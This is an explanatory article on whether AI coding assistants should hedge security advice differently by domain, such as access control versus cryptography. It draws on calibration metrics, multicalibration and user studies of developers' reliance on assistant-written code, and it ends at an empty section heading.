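# Should AI assistants hedge differently by domain when they give security advice?

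## What hedging, calibration and reliance mean in security advice

AI assistants such as chatbots and coding agents write software, review it and answer questions about how to keep it secure. They are more reliable at some kinds of security work than at others, and their wrong answers often read just like their right ones. One possible response is hedging, which means adding words such as "I'm not sure, but" to lower the stated certainty of an answer. The open question is whether assistants should hedge differently across areas of security, so that people check the answers that need checking.

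### The invoice request

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a web function that returns an invoice by its number. The assistant's code checks that the user is logged in, looks up the number and returns the invoice. It does not check that the invoice belongs to that user, so anyone with an account can change the number in the request from 1041 to 1042 and read another customer's invoice.

This flaw has its own entry, *CWE-639*, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of types of software flaw that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The entry uses almost the same function as its example. The example code builds its database query safely, so an attacker cannot slip commands into it, and the web page offers users only their own invoice numbers. Neither precaution stops an attacker from bypassing the page and sending any number straight to the server.

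Ordinary tests miss the problem because they check what the developer asked for. One test logs in as a customer, requests one of that customer's invoices and checks the result. Another confirms that the server refuses the request after logout. The flawed code passes both. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) separates functional correctness (the program does what it should with its intended inputs) from security correctness (it also resists attack). It counts a program as secure only if the program passes every functional test and no exploit test succeeds. For the invoice function, a good exploit test needs a second customer. Y-Security's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References* (2024), which reproduces a well-known testing guide, recommends at least two users who own different objects, so that the tester can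 log in as one and request the other's data.

The missing check is also hard to supply automatically. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its American and Australian partners warn in *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023) that each case is unique and that no simple library or security function fixes it. For example, only someone who knows the business can say whether the customer's accountant should see the invoice too. The agencies add that some scanners cannot detect the flaw and that others need custom rules. MITRE rates tools that read source code without running it as highly effective, but only for "some instances" of the weakness. In 2019, a flaw of this kind at a US financial company exposed more than 800 million personal financial files.

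### Security domains

A security domain is a kind of security work. The invoice flaw belongs to access control, which covers who may see or do what. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, distinguishes authentication, which verifies who someone is, from authorization, which verifies that they may do what they request. The invoice function authenticates the user but does not check their authorization.

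Cryptography covers encryption, digital signatures, password storage and the generation of random keys. Typical mistakes are using an outdated algorithm or a predictable key. Injection defences stop attackers from passing off commands as data, for example by typing database code into a search box. Vulnerability assessment means judging whether existing code or systems contain flaws, how serious they are and which to fix first. It is more a task than a type of flaw, so a single assessment can involve all the other domains.

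Practitioners recognize these labels to some extent. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks broken access control first, cryptographic failures fourth and injection fifth. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had an access-control flaw and 3.80% had a cryptographic one. These figures cover applications in general, so they can't be used to identify an AI assistant's weaknesses. OWASP also acknowledges that some overlap between its categories is unavoidable. For example, the invoice function's one database query is a correct answer to a question about injection but a wrong answer to one about access control.

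### Three ways to state uncertainty

An assistant that delivers the invoice function could warn the developer in several ways.

A domain notice is a statement that the assistant is less reliable in a whole area, such as "I make more mistakes with access control than with cryptography." It does not depend on the particular answer, so the developer would see the same notice above the flawed function as above a correct one.

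An answer-level hedge, such as "I'm not sure this function is secure," reflects the model's confidence in the one answer it is giving. The model can attach this hedge to a flawed function and omit it from a correct one only if it is less confident in the flawed one.

A specific warning identifies a possible flaw and its location, as in "This query does not check that the invoice belongs to the logged-in user," so the developer knows what to fix. But the assistant must find the flaw before it can give this warning, and in many cases it could then write the missing check itself. The warning is most useful when the right check depends on something the developer has not told the assistant, such as whether accountants may see their clients' invoices.

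### Calibration and discrimination

Domain notices and answer-level hedges both depend on an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers usually treat that estimate as a number. Let $p_i$, between 0 and 1, be the stated confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $B$ groups, or bins, with similar confidence, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

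$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Perfect calibration gives an ECE of 0. In an example from Siddiq and colleagues, a model that always states 100% confidence and is right 20% of the time has an ECE of 0.8.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

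$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

One overall accuracy figure is not enough to show how reliable an assistant is in each domain. Suppose an assistant gives 50 answers on cryptography, of which 45 (90%) are right, and 50 on access control, of which 25 (50%) are right. Overall, 70 of the 100 answers are right.

Suppose first that the assistant states "70%" every time. Its ECE over all 100 answers is 0, because 70% of them are right. But the stated confidence is 20 percentage points too low for cryptography and 20 points too high for access control, which is the more dangerous mistake. The Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model that always states its average accuracy can look well calibrated and give no information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

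If the assistant instead states "90%" for cryptography and "50%" for access control, it is calibrated in both domains, and the Brier score falls to 0.17, the average of 0.09 for cryptography and 0.25 for access control. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, which explains the improvement. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ here. Resolution measures how far the stated numbers separate groups that differ in accuracy, and is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ here. Subtracting resolution from uncertainty leaves 0.17. A domain notice can improve the score in the same way, at least if it conveys the right numbers.

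Real models show the pattern of the first case. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) measured an older model, LLaMA-65B, on exam questions from 57 subjects. Its ECE was lower over all subjects combined than in most individual subjects, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes a hypothetical model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, yet perfectly calibrated on average. Calibration within every group of interest is a stronger requirement, called multicalibration. Neither paper tested security questions, but the same arithmetic applies to any domains that differ in accuracy.

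Even when an assistant is calibrated in each domain, the developer can't tell which 25 of the 50 access-control answers are wrong, because all 50 carry the same "50%". Separating right answers from wrong ones requires discrimination, which is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

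In the example, giving every answer in a domain the same stated confidence, either 90% or 50%, produces an AUROC of 0.74 over all 100 answers. Within access control, the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. A respectable overall score can therefore come entirely from telling the domains apart.

To do better, the assistant must vary its confidence within a domain. Suppose it gives 80% confidence to 25 of the access-control answers and 20 of them are right, then gives 20% to the other 25 and 5 are right. The table compares the three cases.

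| Stated confidence | ECE, all answers | ECE within each domain | Brier score | AUROC within access control | False Trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 90% for cryptography, 50% for access control | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 90% for cryptography, 80% or 20% for access control | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 10% |

The last column shows the False Trust rate, a measure from Siddiq and colleagues. It is the share of all outputs that are insecure and that the model gave a confidence of 0.8 or more. Siddiq and colleagues chose 0.8 as the level at which developers are most likely to use code without further review. The table treats every wrong answer as insecure. The rate captures a real danger, but in the table it gets worse as the signal gets more informative, because an assistant that never states a confidence of 0.8 or more has a rate of zero.

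*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a calibrated model with an AUROC, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, of 0.71, close to the average in the earlier work it surveyed. If 25% of the model's answers are wrong and its makers want only 5% wrong, it must withhold 52% of its correct answers. That loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or above, which no current method reaches on questions of factual knowledge. Separating right answers from wrong ones could be easier or harder in security advice, but the simulation suggests that hedges based on mediocre confidence estimates send people to check many answers that are correct.

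Siddiq and colleagues had a model write 20 programs for each task and used the share that passed the security tests as the confidence in each program. The expected calibration error (ECE) was necessarily close to 0 because the confidence came from the test results. But all 20 programs for a task received the same confidence, so a developer could not use it to decide which of them to reject.

These measures don't work for a specific warning, because it comes with no probability. It makes more sense to count how many of the warnings are true and how many of the real flaws they cover.

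### Trust and reliance

Even a perfect confidence signal is useful only if people act on it. Researchers distinguish trust, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, from reliance, which is behaviour such as accepting or rejecting advice. Safety depends on appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Overreliance is accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong, as when a developer ships the flawed invoice function unchanged. Underreliance is rejecting an answer when it is right, as when a developer throws away sound encryption code because of a vague hedge and perhaps replaces it with something worse.

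Trust and reliance often change separately. A developer with a deadline may distrust an assistant and use its code anyway. Kim, Liao and colleagues measured both in *I'm Not Sure, But*, a 2024 experiment with 404 people. Participants answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. They agreed with it 81% of the time when it didn't hedge, and 75% of the time when half of its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". Their stated willingness to use the system also fell, from 3.25 to 2.91. Their ratings of its trustworthiness barely changed (3.90 to 3.86 on a five-point scale), so those ratings alone would not have revealed the hedges' effect.

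People also misreport their own checking. In the raw data of the same experiment, participants said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on reading the linked sources, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Kim and colleagues suggest that some may have counted reading the link titles. A developer who claims to have "reviewed" an assistant's code may also be overstating what they checked, and people who write code with AI help tend to overrate its security. The medical percentages do not transfer to programmers, who can run and test what they receive. Few studies could provide equivalent figures for programmers, since 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

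Good evidence on hedging therefore has to include users' behaviour. One established measure is the weight of advice, which *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes as how far people move from their own first estimate towards the advice. It suits price estimates better than code, where the developer often has no first version. For the invoice function, researchers would need to see whether the developer adds the ownership check or tries the request from a second account. Chat logs will often miss this because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they record what users say next but not most of their later decisions.

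### Three views on how to hedge

One view is that an assistant should give notices that cover whole domains, because it is more reliable in some areas of security than in others and users cannot see the difference. A second is that it should hedge each answer according to its confidence in that answer, because it gets some answers right and some wrong in every domain, and a blanket notice treats them alike. A third is that it should mostly avoid hedging and instead name the flaws it can find and run checks on its own work, because a developer can act on "this query does not check who owns the invoice" but can do little with "I'm not sure".

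## How developers judge security when the assistant does not hedge

All three views assume that developers do not already check the answers that most need checking. If they did, there would be little reason to warn them. Researchers have tested this assumption by grading security-related code that people wrote with and without an assistant. In most studies, they also asked participants how secure they thought their code was. The assistants in these studies gave their usual output. In other experiments, such as *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), researchers add warnings to see whether they change behaviour.

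### An early experiment with five tasks

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly university students, two hours to write a set of short programs. Thirty-three of the participants could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. The table shows how many answers were secure for five of the six tasks. The researchers dropped the sixth because its wording was too vague.

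| Task | Secure with the assistant (33 people) | Secure without it (14 people) | Common mistake with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | Trivial ciphers |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | Weak source of randomness |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | Paths that lead out of the folder |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | SQL injection |
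| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | Numbers too large for the program to handle |

Many of the insecure answers worked as intended. On the file task, one participant asked for a function that opens only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The participant accepted code from the assistant that checked whether the requested path began with "/safedir". But "/safedir/../passwords" also begins that way, and the two dots lead out of the folder. On the signing task, another participant received code with a missing import, repaired it, wrote tests and submitted the program once it passed them. The tests, like those for the invoice function, checked only that the program worked.

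The SQL result is weaker than the paper's text suggests, because the results table gives a different figure for the control group. The text reports injection flaws in 36% of the answers written with the assistant and in 7% of the control group's, with a p-value of 0.041. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the assistant made no difference.) The table shows 21% for the control group, and the percentages for that task add up to 100% only with that figure. The reported p-value corresponds to one flawed answer out of 14, or 7%. With three out of 14, or 21%, the same calculation gives about 0.3, so the difference could easily be chance.

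The other comparisons also involve small numbers. On the signing task, 3% is one person out of 33 and 21% is three out of 14. Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks in a regression that controlled for security training, student status and programming experience. The assistant's overall effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056), and its effect on each task was also not significant after they corrected for multiple tests. The results for C were inconclusive, partly because Codex often answered in JavaScript or Go instead. Codex is long obsolete, so these failure rates are mainly of historical interest.

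Participants' beliefs are more relevant to hedging. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Within the assisted group, those who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure ones, with average trust ratings of 4.0 and 1.5 on the file task.

The lower figure comes from only four people, and it is unclear what caused what. Doubt may have led them to check the code, or they may have already known about the flaw, which would explain both the better code and the lower trust.

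### Evidence of little overall harm

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Lost at C*. They asked 58 students to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which memory errors are common and often dangerous. Half of the students received suggestions from a Codex model. They found that the assisted students produced severe security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others.

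The 10% is a margin that the researchers chose in advance, not a measured increase. They used a method from medical trials that tests whether a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit. The researchers could rule out a larger increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed their tests (p = 0.06). The assisted group had up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line of code.

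This average hides differences between functions in the same small program. Among functions that passed their tests, those for swapping two items contained an average of 1.17 severe bugs with the assistant and 2.20 without it. For printing the list, the assisted group did worse, with 0.77 against 0.44. Sandoval and colleagues also found that students in the assisted group wrote 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the bugs, so the assistant's suggestions were about as buggy as the students' own work.

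*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment with a newer assistant, also found no clear harm. The researchers asked 159 developers from a freelancing platform to build a small web application with user accounts. One third used the free version of Google's Gemini, one third the paid version and the rest no AI. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security and gave working programs one point for each of five common flaws they avoided. The average scores were 2.07 with the free version, 2.26 with the paid version and 1.81 without AI, but the differences were not statistically significant.

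All three groups were nevertheless confident, rating the security of their solutions between 5.2 and 5.5 out of 7 on average. Developers who work without an assistant therefore overrate their code too, so hedging would mainly address a problem that existed before AI assistants.

### Professional developers with Copilot

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest comparison of how secure developers believe their code is with how secure it actually is. The study covers security APIs, the ready-made components that programs use for jobs such as encryption and login. Forty-four professional developers each completed two Java tasks, one with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and one without. The researchers varied the order and which task was done with Copilot, so that 22 developers did each task with it and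 22 without. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The developers knew that the researchers would assess whether their code worked and whether it was secure.

One task was to open a connection using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic and confirms the server's identity. The other was to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox using OAuth, which lets a program access someone's account without learning their password. Two reviewers independently checked the solutions that worked, or nearly worked, against a list of known misuses.

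| Task | Copilot | Working solutions | Average time | Developers who believed their solution was secure | Fully secure solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Yes | 22 of 22 | 14 minutes | 14 of 22 | 0 |
| TLS | No | 22 of 22 | 26 minutes | 17 of 22 | 0 |
| OAuth | Yes | 20 of 22 | 23 minutes | 17 of 22 | 0 |
| OAuth | No | 10 of 22 | 62 minutes | 14 of 22 | 0 |

Copilot made developers faster and, on the harder task, twice as likely to succeed, but none of their solutions was fully secure. A single misuse was enough to fail this standard, but some misuses were serious and appeared in every solution to a task. No TLS solution checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could intercept the connection. With and without Copilot, most TLS solutions also used an outdated version of the protocol or did not specify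 one. Every OAuth solution lacked PKCE, a safeguard that confirms that the program completing a login is the one that started it.

Even so, developers said they had solved the task securely in 62 of 88 cases (70%), 31 of 44 with Copilot and 31 of 44 without. They recognized that their solution was insecure in only 11 cases.

Only seven developers mentioned security in a prompt to Copilot, and five of them had copied the wording from the task description. Of the other two, one asked for a security review of working OAuth code, received specific advice about storing credentials safely, and left the task without fixing the flaw. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first version of the code accepted any certificate, including an attacker's. Copilot recommended replacing that part before real use, but corrected it only when the developer asked it to double-check.

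Mousavi and colleagues then tested what would have happened if more people had asked. They took 38 saved chats and added a request to improve the code according to security best practices. On the TLS task, Copilot corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and added the name check in 42% of the cases where it was missing. It recommended the check in nearly half of the cases where it did not add it. On the OAuth task, it advised protecting stored secrets but never mentioned the missing PKCE. Copilot could therefore have supplied many of the TLS fixes if developers had asked, but asking would not have helped with several of the OAuth flaws.

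### From writing securely to reviewing for security

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines why developers who know about security fail to mention it. The researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers, then watched 14 of them code with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the 14 chose to add a feature, start a project or fix a bug, and none of the task descriptions mentioned security.

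Many of the engineers had just discussed security risks in the interview, yet none included a security requirement in their first prompt (one passage in the paper says 12 of the 14 left it out). Bappy and colleagues conclude that assistants lead engineers to think about security when reviewing code instead of when writing it. An engineer who requests a function describes what it should do and considers its security later, if time allows, whereas writing it by hand would require deciding at some point where the user's identity comes from.

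Only two of the 14 engineers found a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One had asked for a feature that lets users update their profiles. The generated code took the user's identity from the request instead of the login session, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. This is essentially the flaw in the invoice function, and the engineer spotted it immediately. After finishing the main fix, the other engineer asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it raised one that the engineer had not considered.

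Neither seniority nor experience with AI predicted who would succeed. The engineer who caught the profile flaw had about a year and a half of professional experience, while more senior participants missed serious problems. Two successes are too few to establish what does predict success, but Bappy and colleagues suggest that specific security knowledge and a habit of checking helped.

Most of the engineers rated their trust in the assistant between 4 and 7 out of 10, and several compared it to a junior colleague. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the same caution in interviews with 27 software professionals and in 190 Reddit posts and comments. Participants generally mistrusted AI suggestions but used them widely for security-critical work, and said they checked them much as they would a colleague's code.

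A general hedge has limited effect because a developer who already believes that "AI makes mistakes" learns little from an assistant that says so. The engineers in the coding sessions lacked a cue, at the right moment, that a particular piece of code needed a security check. The setting may also explain some of the missed problems, since one participant said the same output would not have been acceptable in a real job.

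### Coding agents

Reviewing code has become harder as assistants have turned into agents that write files, install software and run commands with little supervision. An agent can build an entire web application. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) points out that the agent's default choices for login and input checking then become the application's security, often without anyone reading the relevant lines.

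*SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 41% of cases, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept, and agents such as Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. An automated scanner found that this almost entirely AI-written code introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by humans alone, and 3.2 times the rate of code that humans and agents wrote together. The second comparison fits the idea that human involvement matters, but both are observational, so part of each gap could come from differences in the projects or in the people who choose to work this way.

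In a survey of about 200 developers who use agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 64% were very or extremely concerned about insecure code. Yet among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often let the agent take at least one type of action without close review. A hedge in a comment beside a doubtful function is useless if nobody opens the file, so a warning to someone supervising an agent probably has to appear where that person still makes decisions, such as in the final summary or a request for approval.

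### Does trust already vary by domain?

Developers' trust varies from task to task, but there is little sign that they trust the assistant more where it is more likely to be right. Their trust seems to depend more on whether the code runs and whether they have heard of the flaw than on how likely the assistant is to be wrong.

Perry and colleagues found that participants without security experience directly copied 25% of the assistant's outputs on the SQL task and none on the C task. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to programming language, because the assistant produced JavaScript easily, many participants did not know it well, and getting C from the assistant was difficult. These are sensible reasons to accept or reject code, but they are unrelated to its security.

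People with security experience were more selective on some tasks. They copied only 7% of outputs on the SQL task, and on encryption they copied 9%, compared with 22% among those without experience. On the signing task the shares were similar, at 17% with experience and 15% without. Yet only one of the 33 people with the assistant signed the message securely. The usual mistake was weak randomness inside the chosen library, which is harder to see than a badly built database query.

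Jost and colleagues found a similar divide between familiar and unfamiliar flaws. Nineteen of their participants said they had taken steps against SQL injection, but only four mentioned cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a user's browser send an unintended request. Among participants who used Gemini, about 10% of working programs were vulnerable to SQL injection and about 95% to request forgery. Gemini seemed to help most where awareness was already high. Its users had roughly half the control group's rate of flaws in SQL queries and password storage, but almost the same rate of request forgery flaws. A warning about request forgery would therefore have told nearly all of these developers something new, whereas most already knew about SQL injection.

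Their participants trusted Gemini less for writing secure code (about 4.1 out of 7 on average) than in general (about 4.8). The difference is in the right direction, but it is small and covers security as a single area.

In the Copilot experiment, 17 of 22 developers using Copilot believed their OAuth solution was secure, compared with 14 of 22 for TLS. But OAuth was the task on which Copilot overlooked several flaws even when the researchers asked it for a review. Without Copilot, more developers believed their solution was secure for TLS than for OAuth. A plausible explanation is that Copilot turned a frustrating task into one that worked, and developers took that as a sign of security. However, the difference between the two tasks with Copilot is only three developers, and Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on these self-assessments.

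Bappy and colleagues report that engineers trusted routine and security-critical code about equally, and that the tool gave no indication that the stakes differed. Some engineers did trust AI with certain tasks more than others, but not always according to the security risks. One would not trust AI with debugging but would use it to set up a new project "without any thought", even though setup involves choices about passwords, keys and default settings that are hard to change later.

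Higher stakes do not reliably lead to closer checking either. In the survey of agent users, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of agent action, they reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports, and the survey data don't show why the pattern occurs. None of these studies compared developers' ratings of their trust in the assistant with its accuracy separately for cryptography, access control and other security domains. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether developers need to be told where the assistant is less reliable.

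## The view that assistants should say which security domains they are weak in

The argument for domain notices is that developers may not discover an assistant's security weaknesses by using it. When the assistant's code fails to run, the developer finds out within seconds. After a few weeks, they have a fair idea of which languages and libraries it handles badly. But an invoice function with a security flaw can pass its tests, and the developer won't learn of the flaw unless somebody reviews or attacks the function. After accepting twenty access-control functions, the developer may know no more about the assistant's error rate than at the start.

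A company or an outside tester can give an assistant hundreds of coding tasks and count how often the results are insecure. On this view, the assistant should tell users about those results when they are relevant. After writing a function that opens customer invoices, for example, it might add: "In tests, my access-control code was insecure more often than my cryptographic code. Before you use this, I suggest logging in as a second customer and trying to open the first customer's invoice."

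To say this, the assistant only has to recognize that returning a customer's record involves access control, which is easier than finding the missing ownership check.

### When a check is worth the time

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) argues that well-calibrated confidence scores would support "rational, graduated quality-control" of generated code, with more effort spent on riskier output. A simple rule shows what this would involve. A developer should check an answer when

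$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the answer contains a flaw (one minus the confidence that it is right), $d$ is the chance that the check finds the flaw, $L$ is the loss from missing it, and $c$ is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss the check prevents.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives failure rates of 13% for cryptographic algorithms, a strong domain, and 85% for cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in another user's browser), a weak one. Suppose that an assistant's answers are flawed at these rates, and that a check takes 30 minutes and finds 80% of flaws. In the strong domain, checking saves time on average if a missed flaw would cause more than 30 / (0.13 × 0.8) = 288 minutes of work. In the weak domain, the threshold is 44 minutes.

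If the assistant gives the same hedge in both domains, and the developer correctly takes it to mean the average failure rate of 49%, the threshold is about 77 minutes in both domains. The last row of the table shows a developer who receives no hedge and guesses that 5% of answers are flawed.

| What the developer believes | Check in the strong domain if a missed flaw costs more than | Check in the weak domain if a missed flaw costs more than |
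|---|---|---|
| 13% flawed in one domain, 85% in the other | 288 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 49% flawed in both | 77 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 5% flawed in both | 750 minutes | 750 minutes |

Compared with the uniform hedge, domain notices change decisions only when the loss is between 44 and 288 minutes. Between 44 and 77 minutes, a developer who knows only the average skips worthwhile checks in the weak domain. Between 77 and 288 minutes, that developer runs checks in the strong domain that take more time than they save. A notice helps most when the loss is close to 77 minutes, saving about 22 minutes per affected answer. Above 288 minutes, the developer should check everything.

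This is a serious limitation, because dealing with leaked customer invoices would almost certainly take longer than 288 minutes. The developer should therefore check the invoice function with or without a notice.

Notices matter more when checks take longer. If the check is an eight-hour expert review, the thresholds rise to about 12 hours in the weak domain and 77 hours in the strong one. It might then be worth running a quick test on all the code and using the notices to decide which parts an expert should review.

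Warnings about weak domains also help when there isn't time for every worthwhile check. Suppose a reviewer has an hour, enough to check two answers, and half the answers come from the weak domain and half from the strong one. Checking two answers from the weak domain finds 1.4 flaws on average, while checking two at random finds 0.8.

The comparison with a uniform hedge also assumes that developers know the average failure rate. The professionals in the Copilot experiment greatly overestimated how secure their code was. If a developer guesses 5%, a notice about the weak domain would prompt a check they would otherwise skip for any loss between 44 and 750 minutes. An accurate uniform hedge would prompt a check for losses above 77 minutes, so it would achieve most of the same benefit.

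The developer can't choose a check from the failure rate alone. If a scanner finds only 20% of the flaws in the weak domain, the threshold for running it rises from 44 to 176 minutes. The assistant should therefore recommend the test with a second account in its notice on the invoice function.

### Calibration within groups

The formal version of this idea is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, developed to make predictions about people fairer. When the groups are security domains, calibration within every group means that, for each domain $g$ and each stated confidence $v$,

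$$\bigl|\text{accuracy}_{g,v} - v\bigr| \le \alpha$$

Here $\text{accuracy}_{g,v}$ is the share of answers in domain $g$ with confidence $v$ that are correct, and $\alpha$ is the largest error allowed. Domains can overlap, so the invoice function can count as both database code and access-control code.

A standard method finds the group and confidence level where a correction would help most, replaces the stated confidence there with the measured accuracy, and repeats until the remaining errors are small enough. In the earlier example, the assistant always states 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time on cryptography and 50% on access control. Lowering its confidence on access control to 50% reduces the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19. Raising its confidence on cryptography to 90% then reduces the score to 0.17, and neither step requires retraining the model.

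Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, tested whether such corrections add anything to a model's own confidence. They had three models write solutions to programming problems and ran tests to see which worked. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave each piece of text as it wrote.

For Rust code, one model, Qwen3 Coder, gave scores that were typically wrong by about 75 percentage points. Ordinary calibration, which applies one correction to all answers, reduced the error to 50 points. Corrections that also used the code's programming language, length and complexity reduced it to 19. For Python, the error started at 25 points and fell to 16. Across all 40 languages in that set of problems, the scores correctly separated working from broken code in 61% of cases before calibration, 70% after ordinary calibration and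 77% after the corrections that also used the code's features.

These experiments support a premise of the argument for domain notices, which is that a model's confidence can fail to reflect large differences between kinds of task. However, they did not measure security.

The evidence in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) is less favourable. They estimated whether a small model had answered exam and trivia questions correctly. On all four sets of questions, correcting the estimates by topic gave a better Brier score than a single overall correction. On three of the sets, however, features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it had considered several plausible answers, worked better than topics. Adding topics to those features improved the score by only 0.001 or 0.002 on these sets, but from 0.125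 to 0.109 on the fourth.

If the same holds for security, a domain's failure rate would add little to a good estimate of whether an individual answer is wrong. The invoice flaw suggests why it might not hold. A model's reasoning shows uncertainty when it weighs two exam answers, but not when it leaves out a question entirely, such as who owns the invoice.

### Unfairness to correct answers

A domain notice casts the same doubt on correct answers as on flawed ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe an equivalent problem in lending. A bank could estimate that everyone in a disadvantaged community has the same low chance of repaying a loan. That estimate could be right on average and still hurt the members who would repay.

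They also describe a case in which different treatment is reasonable. A year ahead, a forecaster gives each day an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another, and both forecasts prove accurate. The mayor of the rainier city complains that its sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's. But nobody could have known that early which days would be sunny, so the forecaster had no better number to give.

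The objection to domain notices therefore depends on whether there is some way to tell in advance which of an assistant's access-control answers are good and which are bad. If there is, a notice that ignores it makes developers waste time checking sound code. Otherwise, the domain's failure rate is the best available estimate of the chance that an answer is bad.

### How wide a domain should be

In one group of exam questions on computer security, Fedorova and colleagues looked at answers with a confidence of 70% to 80% after correction by topic. The average confidence was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50.0% of answers were right when the model's reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. The sample is small, but it shows that a confidence figure for "computer security" can be accurate overall and misleading for most of the answers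 it covers.

Even "cryptography" may be too broad a domain for an assistant to say it is weak in. It includes routine password storage as well as homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Campos and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an example of a task on which a model should be much less confident than on a simple sorting function.

Dividing security into narrower domains requires more test data. A tester needs roughly 200 graded answers to estimate one failure rate of 13% or 85% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Testing twenty domains would therefore take about 4,000 answers for every version of the model. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many.

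Full multicalibration needs even more data, because the figures must be right at each confidence level within each domain. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, for some collections of groups, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the inverse cube of the allowed error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many examples.

Under the decision rule, a separate notice seems worth having when failure rates differ enough to change what people do. With the same 30-minute check, failure rates of 40% and 50% give thresholds of 94 and 75 minutes, so distinguishing the two domains would rarely change anyone's decision. Rates of 13% and 85% are far enough apart to matter. A few broad notices about large differences would therefore provide most of the benefit.

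The assistant must also assign each request to the right domain, and the invoice request looks like a database task. If the assistant only reported, accurately, that it was good at preventing database injection, the developer could be falsely reassured. One solution is to have the model answer yes-or-no questions about each request, a method that *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* uses to form its groups. A suitable question here would be "Does the code return data that belongs to a particular person?"

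### Where the figures come from and how they stay current

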